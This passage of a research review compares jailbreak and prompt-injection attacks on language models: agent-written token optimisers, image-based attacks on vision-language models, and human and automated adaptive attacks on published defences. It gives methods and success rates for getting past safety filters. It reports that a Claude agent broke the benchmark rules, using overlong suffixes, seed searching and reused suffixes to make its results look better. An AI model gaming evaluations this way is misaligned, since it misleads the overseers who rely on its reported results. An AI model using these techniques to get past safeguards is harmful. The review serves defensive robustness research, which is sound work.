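| Best agent-written attack | 2026 | 1.85 | – |

This comparison is unusually well controlled because every row uses the same models, targets, loss and computing budget. ARCA and GBDA, the attacks that Carlini and colleagues used in 2023, perform far worse than the leading attacks. Tuning GCG improved it about as much as replacing it with the best untuned successor, which supports Straznickas and colleagues' complaint that comparisons often run GCG with poor settings.

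Some models are exceptions to the averages. A tuned version of GCG had the lowest loss on Llama 2, at 3.05 compared with 4.49 for one of the two best agent-written attacks. An older attack also did best on the smallest model, a Gemma with 2 billion parameters.

On one of the five models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the random-target test also shows whether attacks find solutions known to exist. Each attack has 15 free tokens and must make the model produce ten random ones. On the targets used for development, the best tuned older attack reached a loss of 1.70 and Claude's attack reached 0.12. At a loss of 1.70, a typical target token has a probability of 18 per cent, and ten such tokens in a row have a probability of about 4 in 100 million. At 0.12, the probability is 89 per cent for one token and 30 per cent for all ten. On new targets, the loss was 2.45 for the older attack and 0.26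 for Claude's.

Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, began its attack by copying the target into the prompt, which was possible because the ten target tokens fit inside the 15 free ones. This shortcut reached a loss of 0.04 on new targets, which shows that inputs with a very low loss exist for them. The older attacks failed to find such inputs even after tuning. Panfilov and colleagues left the shortcut out of their main comparison because it is a trick for choosing the starting text, not a better search.

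### What the agents changed

Claude's best attack on random targets combines two published ideas. It keeps a mixture of tokens at each position, as GBDA does, but gradually narrows the mixture as the model gets more of the target right. It also rescales the gradient inside the network to give more weight to the part that flows through the direct connections between layers. An agent running Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same algorithm with different settings.

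To attack OpenAI's open safety filter, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, Claude added two steps to GCG. After testing single swaps, the attack takes the seven best and tries the top two together, then the top three, and so on. At regular intervals, it also randomly changes a few tokens in the best suffix and restarts from there, which helps it get past points where no single swap lowers the loss.

This attack got 32 of 40 queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past the filter (80 per cent), while the best older attack succeeded on 19 (47.5 per cent). With so few queries, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 65 to 90 per cent for the new attack and 33 to 63 per cent for the older one. The intervals do not quite overlap, so the new attack is probably better, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

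The first version of *Claudini*, from March 2026, reported success rates on this filter of at most 10 per cent for the older attacks and 40 per cent for the best agent-written one. Both figures have since risen a great deal, although OpenAI's weights are the same. A different target text, a larger budget or better tuning could each produce such a rise, and all three are changes to the attack. A reader of the March figures could easily have concluded that the filter resisted GCG and its relatives.

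The agents also took shortcuts that made the search look better than it was. Late in its first run against the filter, Claude used longer suffixes than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started each run from the previous run's best suffix. The training loss fell to 0.028, but the attacks worked poorly on new targets, and Panfilov and colleagues excluded them. Reusing the best suffix resembles self-transfer, which Andriushchenko and colleagues used openly. It can be a good attack, but it invalidates a test meant to give every method the same budget.

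### A model trained to resist injections

The attacks developed on random targets also worked on Meta-SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues had trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. The agents had never optimised against this model or for prompt injection. On 50 held-out tasks, the best attacks by Claude and Kimi made the 70-billion-parameter version print a chosen word every time (confidence interval about 93 to 100 per cent), while the best tuned older attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time (about 69 to 90 per cent). On the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's attack succeeded 92 per cent of the time and Claude's 84 per cent.

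In Chen and colleagues' test with GCG, the defence seemed to halve the attacker's success. With a success rate of 100 per cent, that benefit disappears on this measure, although the defence may still make attacks take more effort. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two tests use different set-ups and Panfilov and colleagues ran the larger model at reduced numerical precision.

Some of the successes in the 100 per cent figure may also be impossible to reproduce by sending only text. The attacks worked directly on token numbers, and converting a token sequence to text and back sometimes produces different tokens. Hofer and colleagues rejected every candidate that changed in this way, but Panfilov and colleagues did not, so typing out one of the Panfilov suffixes might give the model different tokens from the ones that worked.

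### Old models, open weights and recycled ideas

Most of the models in these comparisons are small or old. Vicuna and Llama 2, for example, date from 2023, and nobody uses them to judge the safety of a current product. But better search also raised the success rate on the gpt-oss filter and Meta-SecAlign, which are both from 2025 and were built to resist misuse or manipulation. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to the chatbots of 2023.

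The newest commercial models are harder to judge, because outsiders can't run gradient attacks on them. Outsiders can instead optimise a suffix on an open model and test whether it transfers to a commercial one. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried several such suffixes on each request and counted the request as broken if any of them worked. They succeeded on 86.6 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5, 46.9 per cent with GPT-4 and 2.1 per cent with Claude 2. By 2026, according to Hofer and colleagues, injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

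This could mean that the newer model is more robust, or only that it differs more from the open ones. Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers. They also found that running GCG for too long could make its suffixes transfer less well, even as the loss on the open models fell. Better search on one model is therefore a poor way to measure another model's robustness. When Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5 directly with TAP, about 5 per cent of attempts succeeded, and with four attempts per task the attack succeeded on about 30 per cent of tasks.

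White-box access matters less for judging whether the older attacks were weak, because the older attacks in *Claudini* had the same access to the weights and still missed inputs that the new ones found. It matters a lot for the risk to a hosted product, and Panfilov and colleagues expect little serious misuse because their attacks need gradients. Random search can sometimes succeed using only output probabilities, although a provider can withhold those too, as Anthropic did. Andriushchenko and colleagues had to attack the Claude models by reusing suffixes found on GPT-4 or writing the opening of the model's reply themselves, so their 100 per cent success rate on those models isn't evidence about search.

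Panfilov and colleagues also concede that the agents mostly recombined and tuned published methods and invented nothing fundamentally new. This limits what the results show about AI's ability to do research, but it strengthens the evidence that the older attacks were not close to the limit, since rearranging known parts was enough to raise success by 18 or 32 percentage points on an unchanged model.

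A more serious worry is that researchers publish attacks that work. Ten new attacks that fail to improve on GCG against some model don't make a headline result, so the literature probably makes rising success look more universal than it is. When Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG on the DeepSeek model itself, its success rate never exceeded 15 per cent, wherever they placed the tokens. Tokens optimised on Qwen2.5 worked on DeepSeek for 28 per cent of requests, so the direct runs must have missed some working inputs. A stronger attack might find many more, but these results don't show that one would. Even on Llama 2, one of the most heavily attacked models, no method in *Claudini* brought the average loss on random targets below 3.05, which means a probability of about 5 per cent for a typical target token. Llama 2 may have no good inputs for many of those targets, or the search may still be missing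 them.

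## Whether attacks through images show that text attacks exist

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would break aligned models, and half of their evidence came from attacks through images. They used images to make multimodal chatbots produce toxic text on every attempt. Such an image proves that some input breaks the model, but a text with the same effect may or may not exist.

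### From pixels to soft tokens

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. Many open ones join a language model to a separately trained vision encoder, often OpenAI's CLIP. The encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small projection layer converts those vectors into the format of the language model's token embeddings. The language model then receives a single matrix in which each row represents a token from either the image or the text (*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, 2025). The image rows are called soft tokens because they don't have to match any entry in the vocabulary. MiniGPT-4, an open model built on Vicuna, turns an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 32 soft tokens.

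Write the pixels as $x$, the encoder as $E$ and the projection as $W$. The soft tokens are $H = W E(x)$, and the chain rule gives the gradient of the token-forcing loss with respect to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_H \mathcal{L}$$

Every operation on this path is smooth, so an attacker can run projected gradient descent on the image. A small change to a pixel moves the soft tokens slightly, and the language model can process the resulting vectors even though they match no word.

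Pictures are discrete too, because an image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels. But neighbouring levels have almost the same effect, and rounding moves a value by at most half a level. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) round their finished pictures to these levels in *Image Hijacks*, and most of their attacks still work. Rounding a vector to the nearest real token changes it much more.

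### Success on every attempt

Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaMA Adapter, LLaVA and two versions of MiniGPT-4 with toxic phrases and opening conversations from the same sources as in their text experiment. They started from random noise and ran at most 500 steps, stopping as soon as the attack worked. The attack succeeded every time on all four models. MiniGPT-4 leaves the weights of its language model unchanged, so such a model can produce these phrases in a chat, even though ARCA failed on more than nine in ten Vicuna cases.

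Carlini and colleagues measured the change to each picture by its $\ell_2$ distortion, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The mean was 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 0.86 for LLaVA. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a distortion of 0.86 averages about half a brightness level per value. The attack had no effective limit on the size of the change, so these figures only describe how large the changes happened to be. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the other models' mean distortions are only about three to four and a half times LLaVA's.

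A single picture can also make a model more likely to comply with many harmful requests. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) optimised a picture to make MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired it with 40 harmful instructions. The picture raised compliance with requests for attacks on social groups from 26.2 to 78.5 per cent. It also raised compliance with requests about violence and crime from 50.1 to 84.0 per cent, although none of the 66 sentences gave instructions for a crime. The high starting figures show that the model's refusals were already weak.

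Qi and colleagues ran a text attack for comparison, using 32 tokens to match the image's 32 soft tokens. It took about 12 times as much compute as the image attack and reached a higher, or worse, loss than even an image limited to changes of 16 levels per pixel. Compliance rose to 58.5 per cent for attacks on social groups but fell to 24.0 per cent for violence and crime. However, they used AutoPrompt's search method, which GCG later easily beat at forcing Vicuna to produce exact texts. Part of the measured gap between image and text attacks was therefore probably due to AutoPrompt being weaker than other text attacks. Qi and colleagues warn that better discrete search might narrow the gap.

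Bailey and colleagues did use GCG, against a version of LLaVA built on the safety-trained 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They tried to make the model print a fixed sentence, leak the user's message through a fake e-mail command, or comply with harmful requests.

| Attack | Fixed sentence | Leaked message | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified picture | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Picture, changes up to 8 levels | 99% | 73% | 92% |
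| Picture, changes up to 32 levels | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Picture, no limit | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| GCG, 32 text tokens | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |

Pictures were far better than GCG at making the model output a fixed sentence exactly, but on harmful requests GCG beat the picture with no limit and came within ten percentage points of the best picture. The scoring also exaggerates the gap on the fixed sentence, because a reply counted as a success only if it contained the sentence and nothing else. Most of the replies under GCG contained the whole sentence followed by some wrong tokens, so GCG would have done much better under the rule in Carlini and colleagues' experiment, which accepts the phrase anywhere in the reply.

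The last column also shows that the attack with no limit succeeded less often than the attack limited to 8 levels, even though it could use all the same pictures. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the unlimited attack learned to produce the expected opening exactly, without answering the request. This is the same wrong-objective failure seen in text attacks, and it means that even the image figures are lower bounds.

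### Why a working vector may have no working text

Suppose the loss is $(x-0.5)^2$ for a single number $x$. If $x$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the lowest loss is 0, at $x=0.5$. If $x$ must be 0 or 1, as in a choice between two tokens, the lowest loss is 0.25. An attack that needs a loss below 0.1 can then succeed with continuous inputs, but no search over discrete inputs can find a solution.

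The general rule is that adding options can only lower a minimum. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of inputs made of $n$ real tokens, with embeddings of $d$ numbers each, then

$$\min_{H\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times d}} \mathcal{L}(H) \;\le\; \min_{H\in\mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(H)$$

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which optimises continuous prompts for ordinary writing tasks, uses this relation to argue that the performance of freely chosen embeddings is an upper bound on that of text prompts. So if a thorough search over embeddings failed to break a model, text would have to fail too. Carlini and colleagues infer from the success of continuous inputs that text attacks would probably succeed as well, but the upper bound doesn't support that inference.

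The soft tokens that images can produce form another subset of all possible vectors, and that subset needn't contain the embeddings of any text. If it contains none, neither the minimum over images nor the minimum over text bounds the other, and a text might even do better than every image.

The toy example is also unfairly hard on text, because it has one position and two tokens. Give it three positions, each 0 or 1, and let the loss be

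$$(0.6x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.2x_3 - 0.5)^2$$

Setting $x_2$ and $x_3$ to 1 and $x_1$ to 0 brings the loss to 0. With $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, some text may well come close to whatever a continuous input achieves. But a real network doesn't simply add up its tokens, so this argument makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

Attempts to bring pictures' vectors close to those of text have mostly failed. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) optimised pictures so that CLIP would give them the same vector as a harmful phrase, but fewer than 1 per cent of the attacks worked. They attribute this to the "modality gap", the tendency of CLIP's picture vectors and text vectors to lie in separate regions. Bailey and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to match a picture's vectors to those of a written instruction to say that the Eiffel Tower is in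 Rome.

They then optimised the picture to imitate the instruction's effect on the model's output instead. The picture produced answers consistent with the false claim for 85 per cent of the test questions, and the written instruction did so for all of them. An image can therefore copy much of a text's effect without having similar vectors. This makes the distance between adversarial pictures and text weaker evidence against the conjecture. However, the experiment only found a picture that imitates a given text, and the conjecture requires a text that imitates a given picture.

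### How much room a picture has

Images might also succeed because they give the attacker more to work with. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 300 bits:

$$20 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 299$$

A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values of 8 bits each, or about 1.2 million bits. Qi and colleagues compare the number of possible pictures and texts that fill the same 32 positions in MiniGPT-4. They count about $10^{362{,}507}$ pictures and, for a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $10^{128}$ texts.

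The size of the input can limit which exact texts an attacker can make a model produce. A model that always picks its most probable token gives one reply to each prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 times as many 21-token texts as 20-token prompts, so 20-token prompts can't produce all of those texts. By the same count, an image could in principle specify about 80,000 tokens. This limit doesn't explain why GCG did so badly on Bailey and colleagues' fixed sentence, which is much shorter than the 32 tokens the attacker controlled.

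For a jailbreak, 300 bits may be plenty, since many different replies count as success. If one suffix in $10^{12}$ works, specifying a working suffix takes about 40 bits. The pixel count also overstates how much an attacker can vary the model's input, because the encoder reduces the picture to a limited number of vectors, and many pictures produce nearly the same vectors.

Still, the best evidence on transfer suggests that many different pictures can break a given model. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. A picture optimised against one model always broke it, usually even for requests the attacker hadn't trained on. A picture optimised against eight models broke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to break one. Yet neither kind of picture worked on models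 outside the attacked set. If one picture can break eight models without extra optimisation, there must be a huge number that break any one of them, and nothing in the optimisation favours those that also break a ninth.

Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. When the second model differed only in having extra training data, its rate of harmful answers rose from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent on the attacked model. Attacking eight close relatives of a target at once brought transfer near the maximum. But an image made for one model failed on another that started from the same encoder, language model and connector, and differed only because its developers had first trained the connector alone. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes visual information into its language model.

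Typed text doesn't go through the connector, so a weakness that depends on the connector's details may have no counterpart in text. This counts against treating the image results as evidence about text. GCG's suffixes, by contrast, worked on several models with quite different training, which suggests that they exploit something the language models share. However, Qi and colleagues found that pictures made for one of their three models also raised the toxicity of the other two. One made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from 34.2 to 57.5 per cent in InstructBLIP, which also uses Vicuna. Schaeffer and colleagues don't consider such increases full jailbreaks.

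### Inputs that safety training never covered

Developers of the early vision-language models usually took a language model that had been trained to refuse harmful text and connected it to an image encoder. They had not necessarily trained it to refuse when the harmful part of the request was in a picture.

Shayegani and colleagues exploited this without using the language model. They took a picture of something harmful, computed its CLIP vector, and optimised a harmless-looking picture until it had nearly the same vector. The optimisation took 10 to 15 minutes on a free cloud GPU. They paired the resulting picture with a vague question about how to make what it showed. When the harmful picture combined an object with written words, 87 per cent of attempts on LLaVA and 63 per cent of those on LLaMA-Adapter V2 succeeded, according to three human judges.

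Gradient descent merely disguised the picture here. LLaVA receives only the encoder's output, so it would presumably have answered the same question about the original picture. Such a success shows a gap in what the safety training covered, but it provides very little evidence about whether a strange sequence of words would break the same model when the whole request is in text.

FigStep is an even simpler method that needs no optimisation. It writes the harmful request into an image as the heading of an unfinished list and asks the model to complete it. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report that FigStep had an average success rate of 66.5 per cent on five open models, compared with 40.6 per cent for direct requests, a difference that optimisation can't explain.

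Schaeffer and colleagues point out that connecting an image network to a language model can accidentally remove the language model's safety training. In their tests, attacks broke models in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had ever had safety training. This could mean that safety training gives no protection against a good search, or that much of the training had been lost or had never applied to images. Lost training is a less likely explanation for MiniGPT-4 than for LLaVA, because further training changed LLaVA's language model but not MiniGPT-4's.

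One experiment, however, gives Carlini and colleagues' inference some support. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) added circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts a model's internal representation of harmful answers, to Meta's Chameleon model. They trained the defence only on text, yet it cut the success of their two image attacks from about 70 per cent to 0 and 3.8 per cent. A text-only defence could hardly do this if images put the model into internal states that text never produces. The support is limited because stronger attacks have since broken circuit breakers on other models.

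### Turning the picture back into text

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*, tested the disputed step directly. If image solutions have counterparts in text, it should be possible to convert one into the other. They worked with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 inside a version of MiniGPT-4, which leaves the language model unchanged:

1. Optimise a picture until the combined model complies with a set of harmful requests.
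2. Record the soft tokens that the picture produces.
3. For each soft token, list the real tokens with the most similar embeddings.
4. Draw several random sequences from these lists.
5. Add the sequences to requests sent to the plain language model, with no picture.

They sorted the requests into nine categories of harm and tested each attack on requests they hadn't used to train it. These are the averages over the nine categories.

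| Attack | Success on new requests |
|---|---|
| PEZ | 0% |
| Optimised embeddings, converted to text | 33% |
| AutoPrompt | 71% |
| GCG | 75% |
| The picture itself | 80% |
| Texts converted from the picture | 85% |

The converted texts did slightly better than the image they came from, and finding them took 0.37 hours per category, compared with 11.2 hours for GCG. For Llama 2, then, converting an image attack into text often seems to work.

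It is less clear how much the picture contributes. The method tries several texts per category and GCG supplied only one, so the extra attempts may explain some of the method's lead over GCG. Niu and colleagues also don't report how well texts from an unoptimised picture work. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the texts carry over what gradient descent found or whether many of them would have worked anyway. AutoPrompt's 71 per cent suggests that this set-up was not very hard.

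They think the conversion succeeds because CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, which keeps the soft tokens close to real words. This fits the poor result for embeddings optimised without a picture. It also fits the one-embedding attack on reasoning models, where rounding to a real token undid nearly all the progress. It fits less well with the modality gap, which kept Shayegani and colleagues from matching pictures to phrases. The conversion may succeed for some other reason, such as the number of candidate texts it tries.

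### When pictures become discrete tokens

Chameleon allows a different kind of test because it accepts images but has no continuous input. It is a fusion model, which means it turns images and text into tokens from one shared vocabulary. Its image tokenizer computes 1,024 vectors and replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed list. Gradients cannot pass through this replacement, just as they cannot pass through the rounding step in the old image defences.

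Rando and colleagues avoided this by training a small neural network as a smooth approximation of the tokenizer. One version predicts the embedding that the language model would receive, and the other a probability for each possible token. They used both versions to optimise images on 80 harmful requests, then tested some of the images with the real tokenizer. Without an attack, Chameleon complied with 2.5 per cent of the requests.

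| Attack | Through the stand-in | Through the real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, predicted embeddings | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Picture, predicted token probabilities | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG, 20 text tokens | – | 63.8% |

The abstract reports that images succeed on 72.5 per cent of prompts and outperform text. That figure comes from a single image made for many requests with the predicted-embedding stand-in. In the test above, all the images made with that stand-in failed with the real tokenizer. An image file that someone could actually send to Chameleon did worse than GCG, even though GCG ran for only 200 steps instead of the usual 500.

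The drop from 70.0 to 0 per cent shows the gap from the $(x-0.5)^2$ example in practice. The optimiser found vectors that break the model, but the nearest valid tokens didn't break it. Again, 0 per cent is only the success rate of one search. The second stand-in found working pictures for nearly half of the same requests, because its outputs stay closer to real tokens.

Even that result depended on the temperature $T$, a setting that divides the scores before they become probabilities. The second stand-in otherwise gives almost all the probability to one token, which leaves hardly any gradient towards the others, so Rando and colleagues used a higher temperature to spread the probability out. If two tokens score 12 and 0, the second has a probability of about 0.000006 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.12 at a temperature of 6.

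| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success through the stand-in | 12.9% | 25.6% | 34.7% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 25.6% |
| Success through the real tokenizer | 0.0% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 47.5% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

Someone who left the temperature at 1 would have found no picture that still worked with the real tokenizer, and might have called the model robust. Even the best temperature may not produce the strongest possible attack. Athalye and colleagues' method would have computed the loss with the real tokenizer at every step, whereas these pictures were passed through it only after the optimisation.

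Chameleon also helps show whether image attacks benefit more from controlling many tokens or from being easier to search for. The image fills 1,024 token positions and the GCG suffix fills 20, so the image attacker could choose about 50 times as many tokens. The image attack still did not beat GCG when it had to use real image tokens, which suggests that the large advantage of image attacks on earlier models came more from continuous inputs than from the size of the image. This is only one model, and a better discrete search over image tokens could change the comparison.

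### Whether the gap persists

Carlini and colleagues conjectured, from the success of attacks through images, that text attacks also existed. Their inference was not a proof, but its conclusion was right for the chatbots of 2023. GCG and its successors established this by finding text that made Vicuna and Llama 2 comply with all or nearly all of the test requests.

Image attacks can also fail on newer open models, so a continuous input doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Cui and colleagues repeated Qi and colleagues' method on Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with full access to its weights. With the resulting picture, the model answered 0.95 per cent of the requests in one test set, compared with 18.4 per cent with no attack. An attack that optimises a picture and a text suffix together succeeded on 97.8 per cent of the same requests. The older method optimises the picture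 to elicit derogatory sentences rather than compliance, an objective that probably suited this model badly.

Cui and colleagues' own attack, UltraBreak, was designed to transfer between models. It rotates, resizes and shifts the picture at random during optimisation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and rewards replies close in meaning to the target instead of requiring exact words. These restrictions greatly reduce how freely the picture can vary, and shapes resembling letters begin to appear in it. A picture made only on Qwen2-VL succeeded on five other open models in an average of 52 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the test set, compared with 6 to 41 per cent without an attack. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that earlier pictures failed to transfer because they had too many degrees of freedom.

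Some of the gain comes from text, because UltraBreak also tells the model how to begin its reply. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, this text alone succeeded on 91 per cent of requests to LLaVA, and adding the picture raised that only to 93 per cent. On GLM-4.1V, a reasoning model, the text alone succeeded on 2 per cent and the full attack on 30 per cent, so nearly all of the attack's success there depended on the picture.

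Commercial models were harder to break. On a milder set of requests, UltraBreak raised the success rate from 26 per cent without an attack to 39 per cent on GPT-4.1-nano, from 28 to 42 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 6 to 16 per cent on Claude 3 Haiku. All three are small models released before 2026. Cui and colleagues did not run a text-only optimiser such as GCG, so their results show that images still help an attacker, but not how much more they help than text.

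How image attacks compare with text attacks depends on the model's design and the attacker's goal. Images had a large advantage for exact control of models with soft tokens, a small one for harmful requests to the LLaVA model that Bailey and colleagues tested, and none on Chameleon with its real tokenizer. Carlini and colleagues expected audio to open further weaknesses, and an attacker can slightly change each number in a sound recording, as in an image. But a developer can convert sound into discrete tokens, as Chameleon does with images, and an attacker would then face the same broken gradient. None of these experiments covers audio or the frontier models of late 2026, so they don't show whether images or sound give attackers an advantage over text on those models.

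## Whether people and language models find what optimisers miss

Token optimisers and gradient attacks on images both change an input piece by piece and keep the changes that lower a loss. People who attack chatbots usually change what a message means instead, for example by giving the request a new purpose or spreading it over several questions, and they read each reply before deciding what to try next. Language models can attack in the same way. Some researchers think a language model's robustness should be tested against these attackers, and that a test with token optimisers measures the wrong thing.

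A token optimiser needs many steps to change a text's meaning. If a successful rewording differs from the original request in 30 tokens, an optimiser that swaps one token at a time has to pass through 29 texts that mix the two, and there is no reason to expect their loss to fall steadily along the way. A person can write the whole rewording at once. People also learn more from a failed attempt, because a refusal often reveals what the model objected to, while the optimiser gets only a single number, the loss.

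Nasr and colleagues argue for this view from the history of the field. On images, programs that need little compute, such as projected gradient descent, find adversarial inputs far better than any person could, so researchers came to rely on them. In computer security, people find most of the best attacks and use programs as tools. They think that language models are closer to the computer security case. They call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend attacks that work on the wording directly.

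### Four kinds of attacker against twelve defences

They tested this on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The paper came out in October 2025, and Nasr and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used four kinds of attacker:

- GCG, as Zou and colleagues published it.
- A language model without safety training, which writes an attack, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for up to five rounds. It does this 32 times per request, and reinforcement learning then makes its higher-scoring attacks more likely.
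- A guided search, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model grades the results from 1 to 10. Each search may query the target up to 800 times.
- More than 500 people, who competed online for $20,000 in prizes and could watch the target's reasoning and actions after each attempt.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90 per cent against most of the defences. The table gives some examples. In the first four rows, the target is an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

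| Defence | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | Guided search |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | Guided search |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | Guided search |
| PIGuard (a separate model that screens for injections) | 0% | 71% | Guided search |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% | Guided search |
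| Circuit breakers | At most 23% | 100% | Reinforcement learning |

PIGuard held up best, but it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 74 per cent to 39 per cent.

The result on circuit breakers is the most informative about how to search. GCG had mostly failed against them in the designers' own tests, but the reinforcement-learning attacker, which could choose its wording freely, succeeded every time. Its score combined a harm classifier with the probability of a target text, which is close to the token-forcing loss that GCG minimises, so the objective alone can't explain GCG's failures.

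Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers, though their own figures show that it slightly increased the effort an attack took. The guided search broke every scenario on the ordinary Llama 3.3 model, with a median of 14 queries per success. On the Meta-SecAlign version it needed a median of 37, which is 2.6 times as many but still a small number. Chen and colleagues have also applied their training to newer models. They report that on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's injections from 26.7 to 2.2 per cent. These are again fixed attacks, so the result is little evidence of how the new model would fare against a guided search.

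The search also succeeded more often when the rewriting model was told how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, its success rate rose from 76 per cent with no information about the defence to 95 per cent with that explanation.

GPT-5 Mini resisted noticeably better than the other models. Attacks on it succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios with no added defence and in 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel would break it as well, which is plausible but still a prediction.

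The study is weaker evidence about gradient attacks than its conclusions suggest. Nasr and colleagues used the attack they expected to work best against each defence, and ran GCG against only one of the twelve defences, an optimised safety prompt called RPO. GCG succeeded 96 per cent of the time against RPO, compared with 98 per cent for reinforcement learning. Their low opinion of gradient attacks is therefore based on earlier work and on how much tuning these attacks need.

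### Why the human score pools many people

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the guided search and the competition for 29 scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence. The search broke 69 per cent of them, and people broke all of them. But a scenario counted as broken by people if anyone succeeded, and up to several hundred people tried each one.

Pooling makes a large difference. If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one does is

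$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 200 people independently has a 2 per cent chance of a successful attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 98 per cent. The group can therefore succeed almost every time even though most of its members fail.

Pooling results makes sense because one success is enough to show that a scenario can be broken, and averaging would mix experts with beginners and with people who gave up after two attempts. The pooled figure is the better estimate of whether a scenario can be broken, but it doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than the program.

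The result is much closer when the search is compared with individual people. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the search, which broke 69 per cent and beat the other two people. The search also had only one run per scenario. If every scenario were equally hard and the runs were independent, three runs would raise its success rate to 97 per cent. Some scenarios are surely harder than others, so the real gain would be smaller, but Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help considerably.

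The share of submissions that worked is a poor substitute for either measure. In one challenge, 9.3 per cent of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8 per cent succeeded after the organisers added a filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Prizes went to the shortest working attack, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions, which could inflate the rate. In a challenge where the prompt repeated the user's request after the untrusted text, 0.2 or 0.3 per cent of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini. At the lower rate, a tester who sent 100 attempts of similar quality would have an 82 per cent chance of finding no working attack.

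### Human conversations in 2024

An earlier study found a wide gap between the success rates of human and automated attacks. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defences, all built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 240 harmful requests. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation of any length. If the first result was incomplete or a reviewer rejected it, a second and sometimes a third person tried. The six automated attacks had to work in a single message. The table gives success rates in per cent.

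| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Any of the automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 2.9 | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.9 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA (trains refusals partway through an answer) | 35.0 | 29.6 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet (a commercial model with circuit breakers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.4 |

The automated results for Cygnet come from its designers, who may have used different settings, so that row is only a rough comparison. If it is roughly right, automated attacks ranked these two defences in the wrong order. Cygnet looked safer than the open version of circuit breakers under automated attacks, but people found Cygnet easier to break.

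The red-teamers' comments help explain how they succeeded. Several noticed that the open circuit-breaker model started producing gibberish when particular words came up, so they identified those words and avoided them. An optimiser that only measures the probability of a fixed opening cannot detect this pattern.

PAIR also rewrites requests in ordinary language, but it did little better than GCG on the two open defences that held up best, so searching by meaning was not enough by itself. People had other advantages, including skill, half an hour to think, a choice of three randomness settings and the freedom to send several messages. About 92 per cent of their successes took more than one turn, but the extra turns may not have been necessary, because nobody had to look for a one-message version. For much the same reasons, Li, Han and colleagues warn against reading the table as a direct comparison.

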